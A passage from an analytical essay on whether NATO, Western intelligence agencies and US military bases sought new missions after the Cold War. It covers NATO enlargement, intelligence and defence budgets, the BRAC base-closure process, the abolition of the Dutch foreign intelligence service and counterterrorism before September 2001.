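The simple realist prediction fits these cases badly. NATO was the only one of the three that had clearly lost its enemy, and it was also the only one that survived. SEATO closed two years after communists had taken power in South Vietnam, Cambodia and Laos, so it ended because of defeat, which Joffe considered as fatal to alliances as victory.

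SEATO supports Wallander's theory fairly well. It had an office in Bangkok and held exercises, but it had no joint command or forces of its own, so there was little to adapt. The Warsaw Pact is harder for her theory to explain. It had a joint command, and because its armies mostly used Soviet weapons, their equipment was probably more compatible than NATO's. But a Soviet officer always led that command, and the Pact's one large joint operation was the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia, one of its own members. The eastern Europeans did not want to find new uses for it.

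Waltz's argument easily explains the end of the Warsaw Pact, which collapsed once Moscow stopped holding it together. McCalla's point about the members' wishes fits all three cases but doesn't explain why they had those wishes. The Warsaw Pact suggests that useful institutions aren't enough to preserve an alliance if most members see the strongest member as the danger. NATO had both useful institutions and American support, so it is harder to tell whether American support would have been enough on its own.

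### Enlargement and Russia

Taking in new members gave NATO a task that could last for decades. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined in 1999, and eleven more countries followed by 2020, including the three Baltic states, which had been part of the Soviet Union. NATO's supporters hoped it would do for eastern Europe what it had done for West Germany after 1955, by tying the region's armies to those of its neighbours and putting them under civilian control.

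Waltz saw more ordinary motives for enlargement. President Clinton promoted it in Milwaukee, Cleveland and Detroit, which had many voters of east European descent, and American arms companies lobbied for it because new members would have to buy modern weapons. In a speech in the Congressional Record (1995), a senator warned of possible flash points from Kosovo to the Polish-Ukrainian border and asked whether rapid enlargement would lead to direct American military involvement.

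The main dispute has been about Russia. Waltz argued in 2000 that enlargement drew a new line across Europe, weakened the Russians who were most friendly to democracy, and had "no logical stopping place west of Russia". Many Russians believed enlargement broke a promise. American and German officials had talked in 1990 about not extending NATO eastward, but no treaty ruled it out. In 2008 the allies declared that Ukraine and Georgia would one day become members, but gave no date and offered no protection in the meantime. Critics think this gave Russia a grievance and a reason to act before the two countries joined.

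Defenders of enlargement reply that the eastern countries asked to join and had good historical reasons to fear Russia. Russia has since invaded Georgia and Ukraine, which were outside NATO, but has never invaded a member. When Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Ukrainian law ruled out joining any military alliance, and the crisis had begun over a trade agreement with the European Union. Finland's entry in 2023 more than doubled NATO's land border with Russia, and Russia did not respond by attacking Finland. Critics answer that Ukraine has always mattered far more to Moscow than Finland has.

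Enlargement probably soured relations with Russia, but it is less convincing as the main cause of the full-scale invasion of 2022. Ukraine had no prospect of joining NATO soon, and President Putin had published an essay the year before arguing that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, which is a reason to want Ukraine regardless of what NATO does.

### Back to the founding threat

In 2010 the allies adopted another Strategic Concept, which gave NATO three core tasks. IPI's *Background Elements on NATO's New Strategic Concept* (2010) lists them as collective defence, crisis management and cooperative security, which meant working with countries and organisations outside the alliance. The members still hoped for a real partnership with Russia and thought a conventional attack on their territory unlikely.

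NATO's members began to change course after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. That year they set up a force that could move within days and promised to aim to spend 2 percent of national income on defence. In 2017 they stationed four multinational battlegroups, of roughly a thousand troops each, in Poland and the Baltic states. After the 2022 invasion of Ukraine they doubled the number of battlegroups and adopted a new Strategic Concept that named Russia as the most significant and direct threat to their security. Finland and Sweden, which had stayed out of NATO throughout the Cold War, joined.

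NATO entered 2026 with 32 members, twice as many as in 1990. In 2025 they had set a target of spending 5 percent of national income on defence and related needs by 2035. But relations between the United States and its allies were unsettled. The United States provides most of NATO's strength, so a serious quarrel with it would be harder for the alliance to survive than the loss of its enemy was. In January 2026 President Trump threatened tariffs on eight allies that opposed his plan to acquire Greenland, a Danish territory, though he soon dropped the threat.

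### Insurance, or a cause of the fire?

In 1991 the allies justified keeping NATO partly by arguing, in their Rome declaration, that "prudence requires us to maintain an overall strategic balance". Wörner called the alliance an insurance policy and said nobody could recreate it overnight. Joffe agreed, and added that if the allies ever needed the "production lines" again, shutting them down would have cost more than keeping them running.

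The part of NATO that its members kept proved useful. Within weeks of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, about 40,000 troops were under direct NATO command in eastern Europe. This would have taken far longer if members had needed to negotiate a new treaty, choose a commander and agree on common standards once the war had begun.

But NATO offered its members less protection than they thought. It had maintained its headquarters and new missions more carefully than its ability to defend its members, the job it was founded for. The United States had withdrawn its last tanks from Germany in 2013, a year before Russia seized Crimea, and European armies had let their stocks of ammunition run down. Wallander had counted the loss of such specific assets as evidence that NATO was adapting successfully to the dangers of the 1990s, which it was. After 2014 the members had to rebuild some of these assets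 at great expense.

Whether NATO also helped to revive the threat depends on whether one means the decision to keep the alliance or the decision to enlarge it. In 1995 Joffe wanted to keep a smaller alliance that stuck to deterring Russia, and he opposed both out-of-area work and enlargement. NATO's usefulness in 2022 therefore doesn't show that enlargement was wise. Enlargement may have harmed relations with Russia, but that doesn't mean NATO should have been closed in 1991.

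Lugar would have said that Joffe's smaller alliance was never a real option, because Americans would not have kept paying for an institution that sat and waited. If he was right, NATO could not have survived as insurance without the new missions. Nobody can test this, but Washington kept NATO going for several years in the early 1990s when the alliance had almost nothing to do, which is a little evidence against him.

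## Did the new missions protect budgets and staff?

By the mid-1990s American intelligence agencies were working on drugs and organised crime, and NATO had sent troops to Bosnia. Budgets and staff had fallen anyway. Intelligence lost less than the rest of American defence, but it had been doing better than the rest since 1980, before most of the new missions existed.

### A fall from a high peak

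The US government kept the size of its intelligence budget secret for most of the 1990s, so the best account of the cuts is in percentages. The Aspin-Brown Commission wrote in *The Cost of Intelligence*, a chapter of its 1996 report, that intelligence funding grew by 125 percent in real terms from 1980 to 1989. It then fell by about 21 percent, leaving it 80 percent above its 1980 level.

It is easy to misread these figures as a fall of 45 percent, from 125 to 80. To see why the fall was only about a fifth, set spending in 1980 at 100. Spending in 1989 was then 225, and spending in 1996 was 180. The difference is 45 points, but the agencies lost them from a budget of 225:

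45 / 225 = 0.20, or 20 percent.

The commission's 21 percent is slightly higher, probably because of rounding. Other defence spending rose by 40 percent from 1980 to 1986, levelled off, and then fell to 4 percent below its 1980 level, while intelligence kept most of its gains.

The agencies had lost a fifth of their money but still had nearly twice as much as in 1980. The comparison with 1980 favours their critics because it starts from a low base. *Intelligence Community Spending* (DeVine, 2019) reproduces a congressional graph in which spending on national intelligence programmes declined steadily from about 1971 to 1980.

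The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which wanted the government to publish these budgets, put the total at $28 billion. In *Intelligence Agency Budgets*, FAS estimated the budgets of individual agencies from a chart that the commission had printed without numbers. It worked out the chart's scale from the budget and staff figures that one of the agencies, the Defense Mapping Agency, had already published. FAS estimated that the government spent about $4.3 billion a year on imagery, mostly from satellites, and only about $1 billion on human spies.

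### Fewer staff, but more than in 1980

In 1991 Congress and the Bush administration agreed to cut intelligence staff by 17.5 percent by 1997. President Clinton later ordered a 12 percent cut across the government, and the agencies extended their reductions to 2001, for a planned total of about 24 percent. In *Additional Views of Senator John Warner*, Warner, a member of the commission, instead dates the first cut to 1992 and expects a total of 23 percent by 1999.

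Despite these cuts, in 1996 the NSA still had 22 percent more staff than in 1980, and the CIA had 8 percent more. If the CIA had by then lost nearly all of the 17.5 percent, its staff must have peaked at about 30 percent above the 1980 level. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence arm, had 80 percent more staff than in 1980, but mainly because it had taken over work and people from elsewhere. The staff figures also miss the most expensive agency, the National Reconnaissance Office, which ran the spy satellites and had hardly any government employees because contractors did most of its work.

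The agencies made most of the cuts by not replacing people who left. Tenet, who ran the CIA from 1997, said in a written statement in March 2004 that by the mid-1990s the agency had almost stopped recruiting analysts and the case officers who handle spies. The NSA was hiring no new technologists while communications were changing very quickly.

The commission wanted Congress to let the agencies dismiss people whose skills they no longer needed, which it thought could save $2 billion to $3 billion over ten years. Warner objected that intelligence staff already faced cuts almost twice as deep as those planned for the government as a whole, and he preferred retraining and voluntary departures. He had a point about fairness, but an agency that can neither dismiss nor hire will find it hard to staff a new mission.

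### Defence spending in America and Europe

The Pentagon lost more. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Budget for FY2001*, which leaves out the cost of the Gulf War, shows national defence funding falling 25 percent, from $402.6 billion in fiscal 1989 to $301.6 billion in 2000, in 2001 dollars. The number of active-duty troops fell 35 percent, from 2.13 million to 1.38 million, and the number of civilian employees fell by the same percentage, from about 1.02 million to 661,000. Defence spending fell from 5.6 percent of the American economy to 3 percent, partly because the economy grew.

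The end of the Cold War explains only part of the decline. Funding had already dropped 10 percent between its peak in 1985 and fiscal 1989, which ended before the Berlin Wall opened. The cuts were also uneven. Between 1989 and 2000 the Pentagon cut spending on new weapons 44 percent but spending on operations and maintenance only 9 percent. New operations such as peacekeeping may explain part of this difference, though it is also easier to postpone buying an aircraft than to stop maintaining one.

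For Europe, the best comparison comes from the spending figures NATO (2001) published for its members. They don't include 1989, so the table starts in 1990. The percentages are changes in real terms, calculated from NATO's figures at 1995 prices.

| Country | 1990 to 1995 | 1990 to 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | −27% | −29% |
| Britain | −23% | −27% |
| United States | −21% | −24% |
| France | −7% | −11% |
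| Italy | −12% | −3% |
| Greece | −1% | +34% |
| Turkey | +11% | +37% |

Germany and Britain made most of their cuts by 1995, the year NATO began its large operation in Bosnia. NATO's new missions may have helped stop the decline, but spending would also have levelled off if governments had finished the reductions they planned after 1990. The increases in Greece and Turkey are easier to explain, because their main reasons for spending on defence did not disappear with the Soviet Union. The two countries were rivals, and Turkey was also fighting Kurdish rebels.

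There is much less information about European intelligence services. Hansard (1994) records that Britain's security and intelligence services together employed 10,766 people in 1993–94 and 10,516 the year after, a fall of about 2 percent. The prime minister refused to publish figures for earlier years, so these two don't show how much the services had shrunk since 1989.

### How Washington set the intelligence budget

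Congress had asked the Aspin-Brown Commission whether the US was spending the right amount on intelligence. The commission first tried to find out how the existing amount had been set. In practice, the defence secretary largely decided it, in consultation with the CIA director. Most defence secretaries since 1980 had started with the previous year's figure, considered whether defence spending as a whole was rising or falling, looked at what new initiatives intelligence needed, and then treated intelligence somewhat more generously than the rest of defence.

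Small advantages like this add up. If the intelligence budget gains 4 percent on the rest of defence every year, it will have gained about 87 percent after sixteen years (1.04^16 ≈ 1.87). This is almost exactly the gap the commission found in 1996, when intelligence spending stood at 180 and other defence spending at 96.

This account suggests that inertia protected budgets more than the search for new missions did. New missions could enter the calculation as "initiatives", but nobody had to justify most of the budget again after the Soviet Union dissolved, because the previous year's figure already included it.

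The commission also considered whether the budget could depend on the threat. It decided this would be difficult, because when one target stopped being a threat, the agencies could usually move their collectors, both people and machines, to another. Satellites and spy networks take years to build, so the agencies design them to be flexible. As a result, losing a target doesn't automatically free any money. A satellite that no longer has to photograph Soviet missile sites can photograph North Korean ones at the same cost.

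Some witnesses suggested paying for whatever intelligence the military would need to fight two regional wars, and using the same equipment to meet everyone else's needs. The commission objected that presidents also needed intelligence from sources that did little for the military. It also thought military needs would set no real limit on spending, because commanders wanted to know where the enemy was at all times, and no amount of spending on satellites and communications would fully achieve that.

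Demand from civilian departments had no obvious limit either. Many witnesses called intelligence a "free good", since the Treasury paid nothing for a report on a foreign economy and the Air Force paid nothing for pictures of its targets. Users admitted to the commission that they would ask for less if they had to pay from their own budgets. Kober had made the same argument about Bush's review in 1992, but the commission rejected his proposal to charge users. It couldn't see how to price a map or an analysis, and it asked what an agency should do if it had crucial information for a department that hadn't requested it or had already used up its allowance.

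The commission found no standard for the right level of spending. It concluded that the country would have whatever intelligence it chose to pay for, as with diplomacy or weather forecasting. Its staff then reviewed the budget programme by programme, looking for duplication and for capabilities left over from the Cold War. They judged that some cuts were possible without harming security, but the commission didn't say where or how large. It also warned that new needs might use up most or all of the savings.

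Warner drafted the law that created the commission in the spring of 1994. The discovery that the CIA officer Aldrich Ames had been spying for Moscow had led members of Congress to propose what Warner called "slash and burn" cuts, and he wanted a "cooling off" period instead. Still, the commission published the comparison with other defence spending, which probably gave critics their best evidence.

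The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Spending and Appropriations* (2013) argues for treating intelligence more generously because its costs depend on how many threats there are, as well as how dangerous they are. An army that can fight one large enemy may not need a separate force for each small one, but an intelligence agency has to assign people to each. Woolsey's snakes would then cost more to watch than his dragon, even if they were less dangerous. This is a good argument for cutting intelligence less than tanks, but it doesn't establish how much less, and it gives an agency another reason to keep its list of threats long.

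### Could the new missions have filled the gap?

Most of the new missions were too small to make up for what the agencies lost. By 2000 the defence budget was about $100 billion a year below its 1989 level, while the Pentagon's drug work cost a little over $1 billion a year at its height. Even if all the drug money had been new, it would have replaced about 1 percent of the loss.

Counterterrorism is a harder test because it grew quickly. According to Tenet, funding for it across the intelligence agencies tripled between 1990 and 1999. But the CIA's total budget fell by 18 percent in real terms over the decade, and its staff by 16 percent. Counterterrorism made up less than 4 percent of the CIA's programme in 1994 and almost 10 percent of its request for fiscal 2002. If the CIA's 1990 budget is set at 100, counterterrorism gained roughly 5 points over the decade, rising from 3 or 4 to about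 8, while the total fell by 18. Much of the gain for this most successful new mission came out of the CIA's other work.

These figures are rough because the agencies budgeted for things like officers and satellites and kept poor records of which missions those served. Tenet was also defending his record after the attacks of September 2001. But he had little reason to exaggerate how small the counterterrorism budget had been in 1994, and the mission would have needed to be several times larger to change the conclusion.

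The agencies did ask for more money and staff. After al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in Africa in August 1998, Tenet asked the administration for an extra $2 billion a year for intelligence, and he made similar requests in the next two years. He received only a small part of what he asked for, although Congress provided some emergency funding. Louis Freeh testified that he had asked for 1,895 more FBI counterterrorism staff for fiscal 2000 to 2002 and got 76.

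Former White House budget officials remembered this differently. They said they had generally approved requests specifically for counterterrorism, but that the agencies mostly asked for money to strengthen their general capabilities and were reluctant to take it from other programmes. If the officials were right, the agencies were partly using a real threat to rebuild their budgets, which Niskanen would have expected, though he would not have expected it to work so badly.

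Still, the agencies might have lost even more without their new missions. If intelligence funding had fallen by 26 percent between 1989 and 1996, as total defence funding did, it would have ended at about 166 on the commission's scale instead of 180. The new missions may explain part of the difference. But intelligence funding had also done better than the rest of defence in the 1980s, when the Soviet Union was still the agencies' main target, so the defence secretaries' usual generosity could explain the difference just as well.

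### Growth after September 2001

The large increases came after al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States on 11 September 2001. The Congressional Research Service estimated that total American intelligence spending rose by about 110 percent, from roughly $37 billion in 2001 to $78 billion in 2012, in 2014 dollars. (It gives the 2001 figure as $34.4 billion in one place, but that would make the increase 128 percent.) Other defence spending rose by 55 percent.

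MI5 grew nearly as fast. According to Andrew's *The rise of the Islamist terrorist threat*, it had about 2,000 staff on the day of the attacks and about 3,600 in 2010–11, and was aiming for 3,800. By 2002, terrorism took up more than 60 percent of its work. MI5 had not spent the 1990s promoting the Islamist threat. In December 1995 it told the police that press reports of a worldwide Islamic extremist network ready to attack the West were "greatly exaggerated".

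MI5 and the CIA were already working on counterterrorism before 2001. Years of warnings and requests had brought them modest sums, and the September 11 attacks brought in far more. This suggests that politicians funded the mission much more because of the attacks than because the agencies had persuaded them.

American intelligence spending fell again from 2010 to 2015, by 23 percent in real terms according to DeVine's figures, slightly more than it fell after the Cold War. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, warned senators in 2013 that further cuts could repeat the "damaging downward spiral" of the 1990s. By 2020 the requested budget had recovered more than half of the loss.

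Intelligence spending rose after the attack and fell as troops came home, which is consistent with a response to real changes in the threat. It may also simply have followed the defence budget, since it stayed at slightly more than 11 percent of defence spending throughout these years. In 2015 it was still roughly three-quarters above its 2001 level. The cuts after 1989 and after 2010 each reversed less than half of the preceding increase.

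### Cheaper than money

Legal powers expanded in the 1990s while budgets shrank. MI5 and the BND were given wider mandates, but MI5 got no extra money for its crime work. NATO's members agreed to operations outside the alliance's territory as most of them cut their armed forces.

Part of the reason is that a legislature can grant a new power while spending very little at first, but it has to fund an agency every year, and any increase competes with schools, hospitals and tax cuts. A power usually lasts until the legislature repeals it, even if the agency stops using it, as the BND did with its searches for terrorists and drug smugglers.

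## What was closed or handed back, and how?

After the Cold War, the United States shut about a hundred of its own large military bases, and the Netherlands abolished its foreign intelligence service. A decade later, MI5 gave up the crime work it had once lobbied for. The CIA, MI5, the BND and NATO all outlived the Cold War, so studying only them would give the false impression that agencies always survive.

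### How Congress tied its own hands

American presidents used to close military bases more or less as they liked. In the 1960s and 1970s the Pentagon shut many that were left over from the Second World War. Congress responded in 1977 with a law that required the Pentagon to study the effects of each large closure, report to Congress, and then wait 30 legislative or 60 calendar days. The Heritage Foundation's *Guidelines for a Better—and Necessary—Round of BRAC* points out that the wait gave opponents time to organise. Opponents could also challenge the studies in court. According to the Congressional Research Service (2019), the law effectively stopped the Pentagon from closing any domestic base of significant size.

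Closing a military base saves each taxpayer very little but can eliminate thousands of jobs in one district. That district's representative will fight the closure, and other members of Congress have a reason to help because their own bases could be next.

Frank Carlucci, the defence secretary, broke the deadlock in May 1988 by setting up a closure commission under an existing law on advisory bodies. Schlossberg, in *How Congress Cleared the Bases*, writes that this spurred Congress to pass a closure law of its own that October, just before an election. Congress revised the procedure in 1990. It became known as Base Realignment and Closure, or BRAC, and works like this:

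1. The defence secretary lists the bases to close or "realign", which means moving some of their work elsewhere. The list has to follow published criteria and a 20-year plan for the size of the forces.
2. An independent commission holds public hearings and can accept, remove or add bases.
3. The president either accepts the commission's whole list or sends it back for another look.
4. Congress has 45 days to reject the whole list by passing a joint resolution. If it does nothing, the closures go ahead.
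5. The Pentagon has to start within two years and finish within six.

The fourth step made it very hard for legislators to protect their own bases. Members could not amend the list to remove one base. They had to persuade both houses to reject the entire list, although most of their colleagues represented places that would lose nothing and might gain troops. The president had already approved the list and could veto a resolution rejecting it, so opponents would probably have needed two-thirds of each house. Members could still vote against the list and tell their voters they had tried, but Congress has never rejected one.

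In 2005 the commission turned down several closures that the Air Force had recommended, according to Roll Call's *Pentagon Must Follow Lengthy Process to Shutter Bases, Cut Excess Military Infrastructure* (2014). Congress compensated places that lost bases. The Pentagon gave them grants to plan new uses for the land, and could sell them the land cheaply or give it to them if they promised to create jobs there.

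### What the five rounds achieved

Congress authorised rounds of base closures in 1988, 1991, 1993, 1995 and 2005. The first four closed 97 major bases, and the last closed a little over 20 more. Other counts are higher because they include small sites such as army reserve centres. GAO, for example, counts 125 closed bases in the 2005 round. Tilghman (2025), in *Excess Military Infrastructure and the Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC) Process*, counts 424 bases or parts of bases that the five rounds picked for closure or realignment.

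California is a good test of whether the procedure kept politics out, because it has the largest delegation in Congress. The Congressional Research Service lists 23 major closures there from the first four rounds, including the Mare Island naval shipyard and the Presidio, an army post in San Francisco.

Each round cut the Pentagon's buildings and other facilities by an average of about 5 percent, measured by replacement cost. Four such rounds add up to a little under a fifth, while active-duty troop numbers fell by 35 percent between 1989 and 2000. So even this procedure probably closed bases more slowly than the forces shrank.

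The Pentagon estimates that the five rounds together save it $12 billion a year, but nobody can check this properly. GAO's *Military Bases* (1998) called the Pentagon's earlier figures a rough approximation, and Tilghman reports that by 2022 the auditors thought the old estimates were probably no longer valid. The Pentagon admitted it lacked complete records of how it had calculated them.

The costs are better documented. GAO's *Base Realignment and Closure* (2022) put them at $64.5 billion by September 2020, $22.8 billion more than the Pentagon first budgeted, partly because of environmental clean-up. If the closures really save $12 billion a year, they repay this in five to six years, or in about 16 if they save only a third of that. The Pentagon had until 2001 to finish the first four rounds, so the programme has probably saved money overall, though perhaps much less than the Pentagon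 says.

The Pentagon was quite happy to close bases because it kept the savings. In 2017 it complained that without another round of closures it would have to spend money on unnecessary facilities instead of weapons. The resistance came mostly from legislators, so BRAC is good evidence about how to overcome their resistance but weaker evidence about how to close an agency that wants to survive.

### Why Congress refused another round

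The first four rounds of base closures took place while the armed forces were shrinking. By 2005 the United States was fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan, and the Pentagon planned to bring 70,000 troops home from bases overseas. It used that year's round mainly to reorganise. The one-time costs rose from an estimated $21 billion to $35.1 billion, mostly because of new construction.

Lucian Niemeyer, who later ran the Pentagon's bases, said the department had deliberately used the round as a "recapitalization tool", meaning a way to pay for new and bigger buildings. He also said the law had limited Congress's oversight of the costs. The all-or-nothing vote had stopped members from rescuing bases they liked, but also from removing construction they thought was wasteful.

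The savings were disappointing too. The Pentagon had predicted net savings of $49 billion over 20 years, which the 2005 commission called "vastly overestimated". Much of that figure was pay for troops who would move to other jobs, and some of the proposals would never have covered their own costs.

The Pentagon asked for another round of base closures in every budget from fiscal 2013 to 2018. Congress refused every time and regularly wrote bans on new rounds into defence bills. In October 2017 the Pentagon reported that 19 percent of its base capacity was surplus, but the auditors found the analysis too inaccurate to give a reasonable estimate. A later Pentagon study explained why such percentages are misleading. If a base has 14 battalion headquarters and each building is a fifth empty, the spare space adds up to almost three headquarters, but no single building has room for another battalion.

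These objections were reasonable, but they were also convenient for any member of Congress with a base to protect. The Pentagon did not help its case by declining GAO's recommendation to set measures of how well a future round had worked. It has not asked for a round since 2017. In 2018 Congress created a voluntary alternative that let a state's governor propose a base for closure, but no state had volunteered by April 2019.

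### The Dutch service that closed and came back

The Inlichtingendienst Buitenland (IDB), the Dutch foreign intelligence service, dated from 1946, answered to the prime minister and had 58 staff in 1985. *Inlichtingendienst Buitenland* (Engelen, 1996), an official history, describes quarrels and staff cuts long before the Berlin Wall opened. In 1983 the official who coordinated the Dutch services felt he had to plead with the prime minister, Ruud Lubbers, not to abolish the IDB.

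In January 1990 the ministerial committee on intelligence met for the first time since its founding session in 1976, to discuss what the opening of the Wall meant for the services. In February the ministers agreed to tell Lubbers within a month the minimum they needed from the IDB. The justice ministry urgently wanted information about drug trafficking, and the transport ministry said it would gladly use the service now and then for shipping. But the foreign minister, who might have been expected to defend the IDB, thought the domestic security service could meet his department's limited needs. The defence minister did not object to closing the IDB.

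In November 1990 Lubbers decided in principle to give most of the IDB's tasks to the domestic and military services. The rest would probably end on 1 January 1994. After pleas from the justice ministry, the government kept a staff of 20 to work on technology, the international drug trade and weapons proliferation, and planned to review their future in 1993. The IDB had found some of the same new missions as the CIA, but they saved only a small part of the service.

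The review never took place. In 1991 staff accused the head of the service, K. M. Meulmeester, of "management by terror", misusing money and having their telephone calls recorded. An internal inquiry found no grounds for suspecting him of misusing money and no evidence that he was involved in the recordings. On 24 January 1992 a financial newspaper published the accusations and some operational details. Within three weeks Lubbers had decided to abolish the whole service. He told parliament that its secrecy had been broken and that the decision would stand whatever the investigation into the leak found. He later confirmed Meulmeester's integrity.

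The IDB closed on 1 January 1994. The last letter it received, dated the same day, was from its British counterpart, which wanted all their correspondence destroyed or returned.

Statewatch's *Netherlands* attributes the closure to a series of scandals. Engelen's account suggests this is only partly right, because the government had cut most of the staff and chosen a likely end date before the newspaper story appeared. But the scandal did take away the IDB's last chance to argue for itself.

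The Dutch oversight committee for the intelligence services (CTIVD, 2011) explains in *On the lawfulness of the performance by GISS of the foreign intelligence task* that the other two services then took over only the tasks that fitted their existing mandates. Nobody took over spying on foreign subjects that did not directly threaten Dutch security, because the government expected no more need for it after the Cold War.

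The government and parliament changed their minds while debating a new intelligence law. They now thought international relations were tense enough that the country needed its own information to decide its policies. The main document the committee cites is from the 1999–2000 parliamentary year, so the attacks of September 2001 can't explain the change. The act of February 2002 gave the task to the military service and to the successor of the domestic service, which set up a foreign intelligence directorate that year.

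The government wanted the new mandate to list "vital economic interests" as a separate reason for foreign intelligence work. It dropped the proposal after members of the lower house objected, and some asked whether it meant building an economic espionage network.

The committee reviewed the new directorate's work from 2006 to 2010 and found that it had become more professional. But it also found that the directorate had used two agents without permission, failed in its duty to protect one agent's security and neglected its agent files for a long time. The closure didn't necessarily cause these failures, since the IDB might have made the same mistakes, but the Netherlands had gone eight years without anyone doing this work.

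### MI5 gives up crime

MI5's crime work ended with much less fuss. The Intelligence and Security Committee's *Annual Report 2005–2006* (2006) put this work at about 2 percent of MI5's resources in 2004–05. If staff were divided in the same way, perhaps 50 people worked on it.

International terrorism took up about a third of MI5's effort in 2002–03 and 52 percent in 2004–05. In July 2005 four suicide bombers killed 52 people in London. MI5 had suspended most of its crime work to free people for counterterrorism before the Serious Organised Crime Agency (SOCA) opened on 1 April 2006, and it then suspended the rest.

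SOCA combined two national police bodies with customs and immigration officers who dealt with organised crime. It started with 4,200 staff and a budget of £400 million, according to BBC News' *Soca*, so losing MI5's small contribution can hardly have mattered. Its first chairman, Sir Stephen Lander, had headed MI5 until 2002.

MI5 had argued for crime work when the IRA ceasefire left it with spare staff, and it gave the work up when it needed them for counter-terrorism again. This fits both the suspicion that crime work was always a way to keep staff busy and the ministers' promise in 1996 that terrorism would come first. Either way, MI5 lost nothing by stopping, because it expected its staff to grow by about 50 percent over the next three years.

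MI5 also kept its legal power to work on crime. The *Serious Organised Crime and Police Act 2005* preserved the crime function Parliament had given MI5 in 1996 and only replaced the names of the old police bodies with SOCA's. MI5 could therefore return to crime work without a new law.

### What made closure possible

| | American bases | Dutch foreign intelligence | MI5's crime work |
|---|---|---|---|
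| Who decided? | A commission and the president, unless Congress objected | The prime minister, after consulting other ministers | MI5 and the government |
| Did the agency want it? | Yes, in general | No | Apparently |
| Who took over the work? | Other bases | Two other services, but only part of it | SOCA |
| What happened to the money? | The Pentagon kept the savings | The IDB lost its budget | MI5 used it for counterterrorism |
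| Could the government reverse it? | Only at great expense | Yes, but it needed a new law | Yes, easily |

The IDB is the only one of these that was forced to close. It was very small and had few enthusiastic customers, and no town depended on it for jobs. The Pentagon and MI5 both gave something up but kept the money. Letting an agency keep the money is probably the easiest way to persuade it to drop old work, but it saves taxpayers little.

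An outside decision-maker mattered most for the bases, because the people who could block a closure would also suffer from it. MI5 didn't need one because it had more urgent work. Lubbers could decide to close the IDB with little opposition once the foreign and defence ministers had shown that they could do without it.

Deadlines helped too. Under BRAC, closures went ahead unless Congress blocked them, whereas an agency normally continues until somebody acts to stop it. Lubbers's provisional end date had a similar effect, because the IDB had to make a case for continuing.

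Having another body ready to take the work also helped. The police had been dealing with organised crime long before MI5 became involved, so no one had to worry that drug traffickers would go free when MI5 stopped. The Dutch government had to recreate only the part of the IDB's work that it hadn't given to another body.

### The cost of cutting too much

The CIA's work with spies and informants shows how a government can lose an ability without deciding to. The 9/11 Commission found that the CIA's hiring reached its low point in 1995, when only 25 trainees became officers in the clandestine service, which recruits spies. In April 2004 George Tenet told the commission that it would take another five years to build the clandestine service the country needed. He was defending his own record, but it does take years to recruit and train officers and to find people willing to spy for them.

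The CIA was hiring fewer people to find human sources just when those sources should have become more important. As World Politics Review's *Intelligence Collection in Transition* explains, the United States had designed much of its intelligence collection for the Soviet Union, a huge and secretive country that spies found hard to enter. The Soviet Union couldn't easily hide its bases or missile tests from satellites, but a terrorist group has much less for a satellite to photograph.

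More recruits would not necessarily have prevented the attacks. Officers trained to recruit Soviet diplomats were not obviously suited to finding sources inside al-Qaeda, and a larger class with the same training might not have done much better. The lack of hiring probably did more harm than the size of the cut, because it kept out younger people who could have learned a new subject.

BRAC had a safeguard against this kind of mistake. Its criteria for closing bases required the Pentagon to consider whether the remaining ones could handle a mobilisation and the larger forces it might need in future. Lubbers, by contrast, asked his ministers only what they needed from the IDB in 1990.

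## Were the new threats invented?

In the 1990s, terrorism was about as good a new mission as an intelligence agency could find. Attacks on Americans were in the news, neither party would defend the attackers, and President Clinton mentioned terrorism in every State of the Union address from 1994 on. If agencies took up new missions mainly to protect their budgets, they should have taken up this one eagerly. The CIA's and FBI's response to terrorism before 11 September 2001 is therefore probably the best test of the claim that they invented threats to keep themselves busy.

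### Counterterrorism before September 2001

The agencies did warn about terrorism. In *Spying Blind*, Zegart (2007) reviewed the threat assessments that CIA directors gave Congress each year from 1994 to 2001 and found terrorism in every one. By 1998 it was in the top tier of threats, and in February 2001 CIA director George Tenet called it the greatest threat to national security. In a December 1998 memo, he had written that the agencies were at war with Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, and that he wanted "no resources or people spared".

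They also spent more. According to Zegart, direct counterterrorism spending grew roughly fivefold during the 1990s. Tenet described a tripling, and outsiders can't settle the difference because the detailed budgets are secret. The Congressional Joint Inquiry, the House and Senate intelligence committees' investigation of the attacks, found that the number of people working on terrorism rose steadily while total intelligence staff fell. But the number stayed small. On the day of the attacks, the CIA's Counterterrorist Center had only five analysts assigned to bin Laden.

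The FBI's record is harder to reconcile with the idea that agencies were looking for new missions. In 1998 the bureau made national and economic security, including counterterrorism, its top priority for the first time, but it didn't move its staff to match. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Law Enforcement, Counterterrorism, and Intelligence Collection in the United States* (2004), about 1,300 agents worked on counterterrorism on the day of the attacks, or 6 percent of the bureau's total personnel. The Wilson Center's *Book Launch--Spying Blind* mistakenly gives this as 6 percent of agents. If the FBI had about as many agents as in 1992, the share of agents was nearer 13 percent. That is still a small share for a top priority, and by 2000 the bureau had twice as many agents working on drugs as on counterterrorism.

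Dale Watson, who became the first head of the FBI's Counterterrorism Division in 1999, thought the bureau might have to hand much of its drug work to the Drug Enforcement Administration. Most FBI managers opposed this, even though the bureau had stayed out of drug enforcement for decades and had taken it up less than twenty years earlier. They had ordinary reasons to object, since the bureau rewarded agents for arrests, indictments and prosecutions. Terrorism investigations produced fewer of these, so agents saw counterterrorism as a backwater.

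The politicians above the FBI weren't pushing it very hard on counterterrorism either. In a May 2001 memo, the Justice Department told its agencies to prioritize gun violence and drug trafficking in their next budgets. The memo did not mention counterterrorism, and Watson said he almost fell out of his chair when he read it. On 10 September, Attorney General John Ashcroft turned down the bureau's appeal for more counterterrorism money.

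The FBI wanted more money for counterterrorism in addition to its existing budget. Its director, Louis Freeh, said it was difficult to tell field offices to do more counterterrorism work without giving them more resources. This looks like an agency protecting all its existing work, including the drug cases. If the FBI had needed terrorism as a mission to survive, it would presumably have moved more of its own people into counterterrorism.

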